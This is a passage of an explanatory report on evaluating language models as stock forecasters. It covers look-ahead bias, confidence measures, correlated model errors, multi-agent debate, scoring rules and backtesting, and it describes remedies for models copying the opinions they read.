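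These returns don't account for trading costs. The high-confidence portfolio gained about 0.2% a day, but it bought and sold both sides of the portfolio daily, so costs of about 0.1% per round trip would have cancelled the gain. Much of the gain also came from small companies. When companies below the New York Stock Exchange's 20th percentile by size were excluded, the high-confidence ratio was 2.42, compared with 2.04 for all news. The results support using inner confidence to discard weak forecasts, but they don't show that an investor could have earned these returns.

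### Could memory explain the confidence result?

A model that remembers an outcome should be confident about it, so high inner confidence might indicate look-ahead bias rather than good analysis. Gao and colleagues' Lookahead Propensity uses the same idea. Chen and colleagues confirmed the link by asking GPT-4o for the daily returns of eleven market indices between 2018 and 2023, without giving it any other information. Inner confidence averaged above 0.45 for the most accurate answers and about 0.25 for inaccurate ones.

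The 5.15 and −0.39 come from news after GPT-4o's stated training cutoff in October 2023, so memory of the outcome shouldn't have affected them. The researchers also ran the portfolios on the year before the cutoff:

| News used | Sharpe ratio before the cutoff | Sharpe ratio after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| High inner confidence | 6.49 | 5.15 |
| All news | 5.71 | 4.24 |
| Low inner confidence | 0.34 | −0.39 |
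| High stated confidence | 5.31 | 3.71 |

The ratio for all news was 26% lower after the cutoff. Memory could explain some of that fall, but so could a change in the market or news strategies gradually becoming less effective. The advantage of high-confidence news over all news is a more useful comparison, because it should have shrunk after the cutoff if it had depended on remembered outcomes. Instead, it grew from 14% to 21%.

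Average inner confidence on news was also no higher in the year before the cutoff than in the year after, even for the companies with the most coverage. Look-ahead bias therefore seems to explain little of the confidence result. But a few famous cases such as Kodak could be exceptions to this average, so a tester should still ask the recall question whenever a forecast on a past date looks unusually certain.

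### Stated confidence and its problems

For the last row of the table, the researchers asked the model how confident it was and kept only the news for which it stated high confidence. This gave a lower Sharpe ratio than using all the news, though after the cutoff the difference could be chance. GPT-4o answered exactly 0.8 in more than 35% of cases, so its stated confidence often failed to separate strong forecasts from weak ones.

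Stated confidence also depends on which answer the model has given. Chen and colleagues chose 500 news items on which GPT-4o was nearly undecided and ran each one 100 times. For the same item, the model's stated confidence averaged 0.034 higher after it answered A, the option for good news, than after it answered B. Either the model is more confident about good news or it favours the letter A. Swapping the letters, as Khaybullina did, would show which.

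Inner probabilities can be less consistent than the ones a model states. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked the open model Qwen3.8-27B linked questions and measured how far its probabilities for opposite answers were from adding up to 1. The error was 0.293 when the researchers used the inner probability of the first word and 0.122 when the model stated a number. The trading result is compatible with this, because Chen and colleagues used inner confidence only to rank forecasts. An inner probability of 0.95 is a reason to prefer that forecast to one at 0.60, but it doesn't mean the stock will rise 95% of the time.

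Inner confidence also responds to whether other people agree. When told that most analysts agreed about a company's prospects, but not what they thought, GPT-4o was slightly more confident than when told that they disagreed. The researchers regard this as sensible updating, and it may be, but a user who treats the model's confidence as independent support for the analysts' view would count their agreement twice.

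### Why a model can be consistently wrong

Repeating a question removes errors that vary from run to run and leaves those that stay the same. If the correct probability is 0.45 and a model's answers average 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.05 between runs, the expected squared distance from the correct probability is

$$\underbrace{(0.65-0.45)^2}_{\text{constant error}} + \underbrace{0.05^2}_{\text{variation}} = 0.0400 + 0.0025.$$

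Averaging ten runs cuts the second part to 0.00025 and leaves the first part at 0.04, so the forecast is now very stable but its error is almost unchanged.

The linked questions don't help with this. Suppose a model copies the "buy" rating in the Calder note and gives "up" a probability of 0.70, "not up" 0.30 and "a gain above 5%" 0.40. It gives the same answers every day, whatever the wording of the questions or the order of the documents. The answers are consistent with one another, but they all depend on the analyst's rating. A remembered price rise, a general bias towards buying or a tendency to extrapolate recent trends could produce equally consistent answers.

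Failing the consistency checks can therefore lower a user's trust in a forecast, but passing them does little to raise it. The tester still has to change the rating to find out whether the Calder answers depend on it.

### Three models that nearly always say "buy"

Asking a second and third model can catch errors one model makes consistently, but only if the others don't share them. Zhang (2026) tested this in *Unanimously Bullish* with daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, mostly in technology, from February to November 2026. Each model made its calls without seeing the others' answers. A call counted as right if the stock moved in the predicted direction over about a month.

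When all three made a call on the same stock and day, they were unanimously for buying 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means that the models are always right or wrong together. Zhang converts the correlation $\rho$ into an effective number of independent voters:

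$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.96} = \frac{3}{2.92} \approx 1.03.$$

By this measure, three models were worth hardly more than one. Each was right 60.1% of the time on average, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time. Three independent voters with the same accuracy would have had a majority that was right 64.9% of the time, because they would sometimes have outvoted each other's mistakes. Zhang also derives a formula for cases in between, which assumes that the voters are equally accurate and equally correlated. It gives these results:

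| Error correlation (ρ) | Effective voters | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 64.9% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 62.7% |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 60.9% |
| 0.96 | 1.03 | 60.1% |

Even a correlation of 0.5 removes most of the benefit of a vote.

### What the error correlation can't tell us

The correlation of 0.96 is weaker evidence of shared reasoning than it appears. When two models both rate a stock "buy", they are either both right or both wrong, so their errors necessarily match whenever their calls do.

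Suppose three people ignore the news and each draw a ball from their own bag of 99 "buy" balls and one "sell" ball. All three will draw "buy" 97% of the time. If the stocks rise 60% of the time, the correlation between their errors will be about 0.96, even though they share no information or reasoning. Zhang's figure could therefore come from three otherwise unrelated models that each say "buy" almost every time.

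Zhang also reports Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for how often each model gives each answer. A kappa of 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The average was 0.64, so the models agreed more than expected by chance. But that figure depends on the few cases in which any model said "sell", only 6 of the 161 scored cases that Zhang sorted into calm markets and markets after a fall.

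The way the study selects cases also hides disagreement, because it counts only "buy" and "sell" as calls and leaves out "hold". DeepSeek issued 205 "sell" calls during the period, more than a quarter of its calls, yet hardly any of them appear among the cases with calls from all three models. On most of the days when DeepSeek issued a "sell", at least one of the others must have returned "hold" or made no call. An investor who saw one "sell" and two "holds" would have known that the models differed.

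The sample is also small. The 59.9% comes from 177 cases, and many of them overlap, because a call on Monday and a call on Tuesday cover almost the same month. Even if all the cases were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points in each direction. A single author chose the stocks, added more during the study, and built the trading system that recorded the calls. The stocks were large technology companies, and the period included one sharp fall, so we can't tell from these results how often the models would agree on a company in another industry, such as a pump maker.

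Better evidence that models share errors comes from outside this sample. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), which Zhang cites, covered more than 300 models and found that their errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was highest among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

### Was unanimity worth anything?

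The right comparison for a unanimous "buy" is the base rate for the same 24 stocks.

| Market | Unanimous "buy" calls | Calls that were right | Base rate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 97 | 61.9% | 53.2% | +8.6 |
| After a fall | 58 | 69.0% | 61.9% | +7.0 |

Zhang concludes that unanimous buying mostly follows the market, with a small part that the market doesn't explain. The paper accounts for this with a proof that, as a shared lean towards buying grows, the models output "buy" for everything and the accuracy of those calls approaches the base rate.

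The differences in the table might still reflect some skill. In calm markets, Claude was right on 48.1% of all its calls and Gemini on 49.7%, both below the base rate. They did much better on the cases where all three models made a call. Perhaps the models made calls more often when the evidence was strong, which would make joint calls informative even though the votes rarely differ. But with 97 overlapping cases, a difference of 8.6 points could also be luck, and these stocks tend to move more than the market.

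A tester can learn more from fewer cases by asking each model for a probability instead of a buy-or-sell call. Choosing stocks so that about half of them rose also helps, because if the models share a tendency to recommend buying, it will then lower their accuracy.

The models may also agree because they read the same text. To check this, the tester gives all three the Calder note with "a buy" and then with "a sell". If all three change their answers to match the rating, their agreement came from one analyst and counts as one opinion. If they all keep their answers when the rating changes but lower them when orders fall further, the agreement deserves more weight.

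### Letting the models debate

Some trading systems have several models discuss a decision before making it. Huang, Alrassan and colleagues at Stanford University studied such debates in *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (2026). Each agent, a model with an assigned role such as judging company value or limiting risk, proposed a portfolio. The agents then criticised each other's proposals and revised their own. Most experiments used GPT-5-mini for every role, so the agents differed in their instructions but not in their training.

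Debate made the portfolios more alike. In a debate with four agents and five rounds, the agents first proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. By the last round, they all proposed between 55% and 61%. They converged mostly in the first revision.

The researchers report that this long debate lost 0.27% on average, while a shorter debate with three agents gained 2.46%, and they blame too much agreement for the difference. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion because the debates covered different market scenarios. The market fell by about 0.4% in the long debate's two scenarios and rose by about 2.5% in the short debate's three. The long debate beat the market by 0.14 points and the short one by 0.04, but these margins are unreliable with so few scenarios. The agents in the long debate converged, but there is no good evidence that this made their returns better or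 worse.

The larger experiments used 35 scenarios from 2021 to 2025. A round of criticism and revision produced less volatile portfolios than averaging the agents' first proposals did, partly because the agents held more cash. Returns also tended to be lower. An investor who wants less risk can simply hold more cash.

Huang and colleagues also tried to preserve disagreement between agents. When two agents' portfolios became too similar after a revision, the system made them revise again and limited how much they could change. This raised the Sharpe ratio by 0.14, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time. Gentler instructions to keep disagreeing had no measurable effect. With a third agent, the gain fell to 0.04 and could easily have been chance. The researchers tried several interventions, so one result at the 3% level is only suggestive.

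The quality of the agents' reasoning also had little relation to their risk-adjusted returns. Another model graded the reasoning in 210 runs, and the grades had a correlation of only 0.07 with the Sharpe ratio. All the scenarios were historical, so the agents may have remembered which stocks did well.

In one scenario, three combinations of models from different companies produced identical portfolios, with equal amounts in every stock. The researchers treat this as a striking case of convergence during debate. But equal amounts are also the obvious choice for anyone with no strong view, so the models could have chosen them independently. Saving each agent's first proposal would show whether they did. It would also let the user average the agents' opinions from before they influenced each other.

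### Do investors who share a model trade in the same direction?

Many investors may buy and sell together if they ask similar models about the same stocks. The conditions for this are present. In Zhang's record, 98% of Claude's calls were "buy", and Chen, Green and colleagues found that models from different companies made similar forecasts for the whole market.

Similar advice doesn't have to produce similar trades, though. Investors ask at different times, supply different documents and often ignore the answer. Some already own the stock and can't act on a "buy" without more money.

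Direct evidence is scarce. Zhang cites Wang's *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and Synchronized Trading* (2026), which found that orders for shares in hard-to-read companies became more one-sided after the public launch of ChatGPT, with more investors buying together or selling together. We would expect this if investors used similar models to interpret difficult reports and received the same mistaken reading.

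Investors would also trade in the same direction if the models helped them understand the reports correctly, because they would learn the same facts. Later prices can help separate the two explanations, since they should reverse if the shared reading was wrong but not if it was right. ChatGPT's launch in late 2022 also came during a rapid rise in interest rates, which could itself have changed how people traded.

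Service outages allow a cleaner comparison because investors lose access to the model for a few hours while the companies and the economy stay much the same. *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) uses outages to study whether ChatGPT affects trading. If using the same model leads investors to trade in the same direction, orders should become less one-sided during an outage, especially for companies whose reports are hardest to read.

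## Scoring forecasts against outcomes and simple rules

A model can pass every earlier test and still forecast badly, because those tests compare its answers only with its inputs and other answers. To judge the forecasts, the tester has to compare them with what the shares did next and with what an investor could have earned without the model.

### Why repeating a well-known story earns nothing

Suppose Calder's shares will be worth $120 if orders recover and $80 if they don't, and investors put the chance of a recovery at 75%. Ignoring interest and any reward for risk, they will pay

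$$0.75 \times 120 + 0.25 \times 80 = \$110.$$

A model that has picked up the same story from the news also forecasts 75%. If that is correct, someone who buys at $110 gains $10 three times in four and loses $30 one time in four, so they break even on average. In that case, the model's forecast for Calder is right, but the price already reflects the information behind it. If the true chance is only 50%, the shares are worth $100 on average and the buyer loses an average of $10 per share.

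In this example, the average profit from buying is $40 \times (q - c)$ dollars per share, where $q$ is the true probability of a recovery and $c$ is the probability investors assume. A forecast helps only if it differs from $c$ in the right direction. A model that herds repeats $c$, so its forecasts produce no alpha and don't help investors notice when the consensus is wrong.

The argument assumes that prices absorb a story before the model can act on it. *Buy the Rumor, Sell the News* (Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4.57 million articles about roughly 3,000 American stocks. The researchers used language models to label each article's tone and event type. They then tracked each stock's return, minus the part explained by the market, from five days before publication to 20 trading days after.

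By the close on publication day, prices had moved by an average of 0.58% in the direction of the news. By day 20, the total was down to 0.20%. The pattern depended on the type of news:

| Type of news | Move from five days before publication to that day's close | Further move on days 6 to 20, compared with similar stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings results | +1.41% | +0.22% |
| Analysts' actions, such as rating changes | +1.12% | +0.10% |
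| Mergers and acquisitions | +0.17% | −0.05% |
| Product launches | −0.03% | −0.18% |
| Economic news linked to the stock | +0.04% | −0.34% |

The second row matters most for a model that copies ratings. The price had moved by 1.12% by the end of the day an analyst's action made the news, and the following weeks added about 0.1% before costs. Rumours followed a similar pattern, with prices moving by 0.36% on the day of a rumour and by only 0.01% on the day of the next ordinary report of the same type about that company.

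Some of the early movement isn't anticipation, because journalists also write about shares that have already moved. When Kargarzadeh and colleagues kept only the first report of each story, the early move for earnings fell from 1.41% to 1.02%. Whatever caused the move, someone who reads the article afterwards has missed it. A company that sells news data supplied the articles and employs some of the researchers. They had a commercial reason to find news valuable, which makes their mostly negative result more convincing.

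### What the placebo changed

The researchers also followed stocks after neutral articles, which gave no reason to expect a rise or a fall. Over the next month, small companies' shares lagged their benchmark by 0.92% and large companies' by 0.34%. Stocks with no recent news lagged by similar amounts, so publicity was not the cause. The benchmark was a little too high for most stocks in this period.

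Once the researchers subtracted the drift of similar stocks with neutral news, returns after both good and bad news were within 0.02% of zero. Without that comparison, the lag looks like a reaction to news. Shares seemed to give back 0.62% after good news, as if investors had been too enthusiastic, and to fall another 0.63% after bad news, as if they had been too slow to react. Most of the fall from 0.58% to 0.20% therefore isn't evidence of overreaction.

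The same drift can make a trading strategy seem to work when its signal adds nothing. Betting against the tone of news about small companies' launches and partnerships earned 15.8% a year before costs, but betting against every small company in the news, whatever the article reported, earned 15.9%. A tester should likewise compare a language model's returns with those from taking the model's typical position in every stock it could have chosen.

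### When prices react slowly

Prices don't absorb all news at once. Economists documented long before language models that prices keep moving after earnings results. This movement may last longer in small companies, which fewer investors follow. Kargarzadeh and colleagues cite work by Chen, Kelly and Xiu in which news kept moving small stocks for days. Zhang and Zhang describe a strategy of trading on headlines that worked best for small companies and negative news, mostly within two days.

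A model could profit in these cases just by reading the news well, so profit doesn't prove independent analysis. The size of the opportunity is also uncertain. Kargarzadeh and colleagues found no difference between small and large companies after subtracting the background drift, and small companies' shares usually cost more to trade.

The exact time of each headline matters a lot when testing such a strategy. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* gives a 2026 example of a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. When headlines were matched to prices by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. Many of those headlines came out after the market had closed, so the test let the rule trade at a price from before the news. When the rule could trade only from the next opening after publication, it lost 0.07% per trade.

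The same paper measured how fast the share prices of ten heavily covered companies reacted to earnings news. In the first hour, prices moved 0.40% in the direction of the news. A trader who acted after that hour would have made 0.41% after costs by the next day's close. With only 143 events, that gain could easily be chance, so the result is weak evidence that no profit remained after the first hour.

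### A scoring procedure

1. Before starting, write down the stocks, the period each forecast covers, the prompt, the model version and the rule that turns an answer into a trade.
2. Use only outcomes after the training cutoff. Save each forecast with its time, and assume a trade at the next available price. Keep the "hold" answers and failed requests in the record.
3. Apply the same dates and holding periods to three alternatives: buying every stock on the list, holding an index fund, and following a simple statistical model.
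4. Subtract trading costs from each result.
5. Subtract what the portfolio's exposure to the market would have earned.
6. Run the model several times and report every run.

The index fund can't replace the always-buy comparison, because the stocks may have been chosen with hindsight. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* used 56 companies that are large today. In 2020, an equal investment in each of the 56 returned 40.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 returned 17.2%. A model that picked from this list at random would probably have beaten the index.

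*The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (Wang, 2026) shows why it matters to compare language models with a simple statistical model. Five language models decided whether to trade before earnings announcements by the same 56 companies, and four of them covered all 598 announcements. Always buying earned an average of 0.18% per announcement after costs, nearly all of it in 2020. A logistic regression, which estimated probabilities from numbers such as recent returns, earned 0.22%. No language model reliably beat either of them, and most of the language models' trades were purchases.

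The market adjustment in step 5 is a regression of the portfolio's returns on the market's:

$$r_p - r_f = \alpha + \beta\,(r_m - r_f) + e,$$

where $r_p$ is the portfolio's return, $r_m$ is the market's, $r_f$ is the return on short-term government debt and $e$ is the unexplained remainder. $\beta$ is how far the portfolio tends to move when the market moves by 1%, and $\alpha$ is the alpha.

In 2022, GPT-5.6 Luna lost an average of 3.7% while the S&P 500 fund lost 18.6%. The model kept much of its money in cash and had a $\beta$ of only 0.29. An investor could have reduced the loss in the same way by holding more cash, so the smaller loss is not evidence of good judgment. Adjusted for the market and three other common exposures, the model's alpha was −3.0% a year.

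Sometimes a trading system's return doesn't come from its language models. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simulated account gained 34.5% between March and August 2026, compared with 14.4% for the S&P 500 fund. The system was designed to use language models as analysts, but this account ran on fixed fallback rules, so its gain is not evidence of what the models can do. The account also fell further from peak to trough than the fund did.

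### Scoring probabilities and profits

If the model gives probabilities, the tester can use the Brier score. Suppose the true probability of a rise is $q$ and the model says $p$. Its average score will be

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first part is the model's error and the second is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The score is lowest when $p$ equals $q$, so a model can't improve it by exaggerating its confidence. A measure with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Another is the logarithmic score, $-\ln$ of the probability the model gave to what happened, which penalises near-certain mistakes much more heavily.

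Nearly all of a stock forecast's Brier score comes from luck. If a share has a 53% chance of rising, a forecast of 53% scores 0.2491 on average, a forecast of 50% scores 0.2500, and a forecast of 80% scores 0.322. The tester should therefore report how far a model improves on the base rate for the same stocks. A score of 0.24 would be excellent for stocks, but in Lu and Zhang's set of world events it would be much worse than always forecasting the base rate.

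A small edge in accuracy also may not cover costs. If a model is right 53% of the time and the share moves by 1% either way, the average gain is

$$0.53 \times 1\% - 0.47 \times 1\% = 0.06\%.$$

A total cost of 0.10% to buy and sell turns this gain into a loss. The same accuracy on moves of 8% would earn 0.48% before costs, so a forecast over a longer period can be worth more than an equally accurate daily one.

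### How many forecasts are enough

A hit rate of 53% is hard to tell from coin tossing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true hit rate $h$, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm, the tester needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.25} + 0.84\sqrt{h(1-h)}}{h - 0.5}\right)^2$$

independent forecasts. For 53%, the top of the fraction is 1.40 and the bottom is 0.03, which gives about 2,200.

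| True hit rate | Independent forecasts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

Most tests are much smaller. In Wang's main sample of 598 announcements, a model had to be right more than 54.2% of the time to reach statistical significance. A model with a true hit rate of 53% would fall short of that threshold about seven times in ten. Only 75 of the announcements came after every model's training cutoff, and for those the threshold was 62.7%, so these results can rule out a large advantage but not a small one.

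Overlapping forecasts make the problem worse. A tester who asks every trading day whether Calder will rise over the next month has about 250 forecasts after a year, but they cover only 12 separate months. Adding companies adds fewer independent results than forecasts, because shares tend to rise and fall together. The formula that reduced Zhang's three models to about one voter applies here too. With 24 stocks and a correlation of 0.3 between the results for any two, each month supplies $24/(1 + 23 \times 0.3) \approx 3$ independent results. Collecting 2,200 would take 60 years. Asking instead whether each stock will beat the index removes much of the shared movement. A correlation of 0.05 would give about 11 independent results a month and shorten the wait to 16 years.

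Testing a model that nearly always answers "buy", as in Zhang's record of unanimous calls, takes even more forecasts. If the model says "buy" 97% of the time, only 66 of 2,200 forecasts differ from the always-buy rule, and only those can show whether the model is better than the rule. Asking for probabilities or a ranking of the stocks avoids this problem.

### The best live evidence for skill

Chen and Pu provide the strongest evidence that a language model can pick stocks. The 20 companies their model ranked highest each day gained about 50% over the nine months, compared with 26% for the index it chose from. They collected the forecasts live, assumed purchases at the next morning's opening price, and adjusted for six common exposures.

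Trading costs don't explain the result away. On average, 57% of the portfolio changed each day, but the gap between buying and selling prices for these shares was only about 0.02%.

The size of the gain is less certain. The paper's text reports an alpha of 0.18% a day, but its tables report 0.33%, based on 158 days of returns. The tables also give an average return of 0.37% a day above the risk-free rate, which would compound to about 75% over that period. The paper's chart shows a gain of 50%, so the lower alpha is more plausible. The 95% confidence interval for the lower alpha runs from about 0.04% to 0.33% a day, so the edge could be anywhere from modest to extraordinary.

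The study also doesn't compare the daily forecasts with a simple rule, such as buying the model's 20 favourites from the first week and holding them to the end. Broadcom, Nvidia and Microsoft had the highest average scores, and technology companies like these were popular with investors. Chen and Pu's adjustment for growth stocks removes some of the effect of that popularity, but perhaps not all of it. If the buy-and-hold portfolio had done equally well, the daily forecasts would have added little to a single bet on a popular group of companies.

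### Longer tests with less encouraging results

Zhu and colleagues tested models on masked shares of 300 large Chinese companies from January 2024 to April 2026. The index returned 36.9% over that period, while the best model, Qwen3.6-Plus, returned 85.3% and the worst, Kimi-K2.6, lost 24.2%. On these totals alone, the choice of model appears to make a very large difference.

The researchers then split each return into three parts: the movement shared by all the stocks, the effect of favouring certain styles of stock (such as recent winners), and the choice of individual companies.

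| Model | Median return | Shared movement | Style | Choice of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |

The last three columns are averages over several runs, in percentage points, so they don't add up to the median return. Qwen's lead came from style rather than from picking companies. All ten models gained from style, including the one that lost money overall, so Qwen's gain is weak evidence of skill, although tilting towards the right style might be a skill.

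Qwen's lead over the index could also be luck. Its information ratio, the average return above the index divided by the volatility of that difference, was 0.48. If this is an annual figure, as is usual, the $t$-statistic for the whole period is only about 0.7, below the usual threshold for statistical significance of about 2. The best of 18 conventional statistical models earned 86.6% and fell 7% from peak to trough, compared with 24% for Qwen.

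The design controls well for memory. In a test of whether ten models could identify the hidden companies, the best one included the right name among its five guesses only 10% of the time. The design also accounts for trading costs and common exposures, but it leaves out news and company accounts.

Many earlier trading systems became known through short tests on a few famous stocks. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists one system tested on three stocks for three months and another tested on five stocks for six months. The researchers built FINSABER, a framework that tests strategies over two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that later left the market. Leaving those companies out would make almost any buying strategy look better.

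They first repeated the original short tests. FinMem's developers had reported a 61.8% gain on Tesla between October 2022 and April 2023. In the new runs, it gained 19.9% with one version of GPT-4o and 5.3% with another. Both beat holding Tesla shares, which lost 20.5%. On Microsoft, the two versions returned −7.1% and 12.8%, while holding the shares returned 21.2%.

A conventional forecasting formula had the highest return on Microsoft, 44.8%, but lost money on Amazon. Choosing the best formula for each stock after seeing the results would repeat the mistake that FINSABER was meant to correct. A fair comparison requires choosing one rule in advance and applying it to every stock.

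Over the longer period and wider set of stocks, the systems lost most of their earlier advantages. They held too little stock when markets rose and took too much risk when markets fell. FINSABER limits the selection of favourable stocks and dates and includes commissions, but it doesn't control for memory, because GPT-4o's training data covered most of the period. Memory would normally help a model, so the poor results are stronger evidence than good ones would have been. However, they cover only two systems, which ran on 2024 models and also appear in *Profit Mirage*.

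*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* tested newer models in a rising market, a falling one, and a crash and recovery. None of its 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the average was −2.3% a year. The average is more informative than any single run, because an alpha below about 14% a year would not be detectable in one run. Runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average.

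The experiment also tested whether reading the news helped the models. The models tended to buy stocks with positive headlines, but positive headlines had almost no relation to returns over the next five days. On average, the two models in this part of the test earned 0.3 percentage points less without headlines and 2.2 points less with headlines from the wrong company. Both differences could be due to chance. The models traded only once every five days, in very large companies, so this result doesn't contradict Chen and Pu's finding about daily forecasts.

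### Why a tie with professional forecasters is different

Language models have become very good at forecasting other kinds of events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. Individual professionals still took the top four places. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the tie applies to the best bots rather than to a typical one.

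The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result for another set of questions. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of predicting events. But the institute last collected their forecasts in 2024, so it had to estimate how well they would do now.

These results may not carry over to stock prices, partly because whether a share will beat the index next month is usually close to an even bet. Many world events are far more likely to go one way than the other, and a forecaster can score well by recognising which. Stock forecasts can also lose their value when people act on them, which rarely happens with election forecasts. If thousands of investors use a model that correctly predicts Calder's recovery, their purchases raise the price until acting on the forecast is no longer profitable.

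The biggest difference between a forecasting contest and investing is what the forecaster has to beat. In a contest, copying a well-informed consensus is a good strategy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that an AI anchored to market prices will move whenever the market moves. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in that argument. But if it is right, such a model could match the best human forecasters and still be of no use to a trader. An investor who buys Calder at $110 needs a better forecast than the one already in the price.

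## Reducing the pull of opinion and deciding what a forecast may be used for

A model that copies the opinions it reads can still be useful. The user can edit the text, change how the model reads it, retrain the model, or limit the decisions that depend on its forecasts.

Any of these remedies, taken too far, can make the model miss relevant evidence. Deleting the whole Calder note would stop the model from copying the analyst's rating, but it would also remove the information that orders fell. After applying a remedy, the tester should therefore repeat the evidence test as well as the framing test.

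### Rewording the prompt

Warning the model about slanted wording is the easiest remedy, but it seems to achieve very little. *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts and managers, reports a test in which nine OpenAI models received the same financial information in positive and negative wording, with 900 prompts per model. The wording had its strongest and most consistent effect on judgments about client retention and drawdowns (falls from a peak). Defining framing bias in the prompt hardly reduced the effect.

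Writing both wordings into the prompt by hand worked best. For Calder, the prompt might include "orders are down 11% on a year earlier, which leaves them at 89% of last year's level". Using a separate language model to find and rewrite slanted prompts also helped in most cases, though it did no better than a person.

Some of that success is automatic, because the positive and negative prompts are nearly identical once each contains both wordings. The experiment shows that balancing removes the effect of the wording, but it doesn't show that the resulting judgments are more accurate.

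Balancing is safe when both phrases describe the same fact. It can mislead if the user matches every bad fact with a good one, because the facts about Calder are mostly negative and the prompt should show that.

### Deleting opinionated sentences

A user can also remove opinions from a document before the model reads it. Hu and Zhao did this by deleting every sentence containing a word marked as strongly subjective in the MPQA Subjectivity Lexicon, a published list of words that express opinions. The table shows the percentage of the models' ratings that then matched the stocks' later performance. The last column is for a retraining method described further on.

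| Model | Rating shown | Rating sentence removed | Opinionated sentences removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.0 | 33.6 | 34.2 | – |
| GPT-4 | 33.0 | 33.9 | 35.9 | – |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 33.0 | 33.8 | 35.7 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.1 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.4 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2-7B | 33.1 | 27.1 | 33.8 | 35.2 |

Deleting the opinionated sentences raised GPT-4's accuracy by 2 points and GPT-5's by about half a point, which could be chance. The gains for Llama-3-8B and Qwen2-7B look much larger, but both models started from the low scores that may reflect a scoring error.

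Even GPT-4's gain may not come from better analysis. With 40% of the stocks labelled neutral and 30% in each of the other two groups, a model that knew nothing and answered "neutral" for a share $n$ of the reports would score, on average,

$$0.40\,n + 0.30\,(1-n) = 0.30 + 0.10\,n.$$

By this formula, such a model would score 33.9% if it answered "neutral" 39% of the time and 35.9% if it did so 59% of the time. Removing the enthusiastic sentences could therefore have raised GPT-4's score just by turning a fifth of its answers from "bullish" into "neutral". Publishing how often each model gave each answer would show whether this happened.

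The method also deletes facts. In Hu and Zhao's sample report on Oracle, it removed a plain list of the company's software products. It also removed the report's main news, that Oracle would gain TikTok's cloud business and a stake in TikTok. It kept one opinion, the founder's view that two products will determine Oracle's future.

Rewriting a sentence is safer than deleting it. If the Calder analyst had written that orders "fell an alarming 11%", a word filter might remove the whole sentence, including the figure, while an editor would remove only "an alarming". Someone should then compare the list of facts before and after the edit, as with the tone rewrites.

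### Merging reprints

Repetition needs a different remedy, since ten neutral reports of the same fall in orders can still move a forecast too far. Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading*, merged repeated stories before using them to trade the shares of small American companies. Their program works in three steps:

1. Turn a summary of each article from the past 30 days into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
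2. Put two articles in the same group if their similarity is at least 0.90 on a scale where 1 means identical.
3. Keep the article closest to the centre of each group and discard the rest.

The trading model receives the tone of the articles left after merging and a separate count of stories, so it can use the amount of coverage without counting the same opinion several times. The paper's main comparisons vary the choice of stocks, the tone-scoring model, the holding period and the trading costs, but not whether articles are merged, so they can't show how much merging helps.

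Merging similar articles can discard news about a developing story. Suppose Monday's article reports the fall in Calder's orders, Tuesday's adds that a customer has cancelled a contract, and Wednesday's covers the cancellation and the finance director's resignation. If Monday's article is similar enough to Tuesday's, and Tuesday's to Wednesday's, the program puts all three in one group. It may then keep only Tuesday's, the central one, which leaves the resignation out of the model's input. Keeping the latest article too would reduce this risk.

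### Forecasting from one article at a time

Another approach is to keep the model from reading all the articles at once. Lu and Zhang had Qwen2.5-7B make a separate forecast from each article, plus one without any article, and took the median. On their 500 questions, this improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. They attribute the gain to removing the upward drift that came with longer sets of documents.

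The result is still worse than the model's score without news (0.159) and the base rate's score (0.127). Prediction-market prices at the time of the forecasts scored 0.074.

A simpler change worked better. Lu and Zhang told the model to give weight to base rates and discount speculation, and kept at most five highly relevant articles per question. The model's Brier score was then 0.184. They changed the instructions and the article filter together, so we can't tell which helped more.

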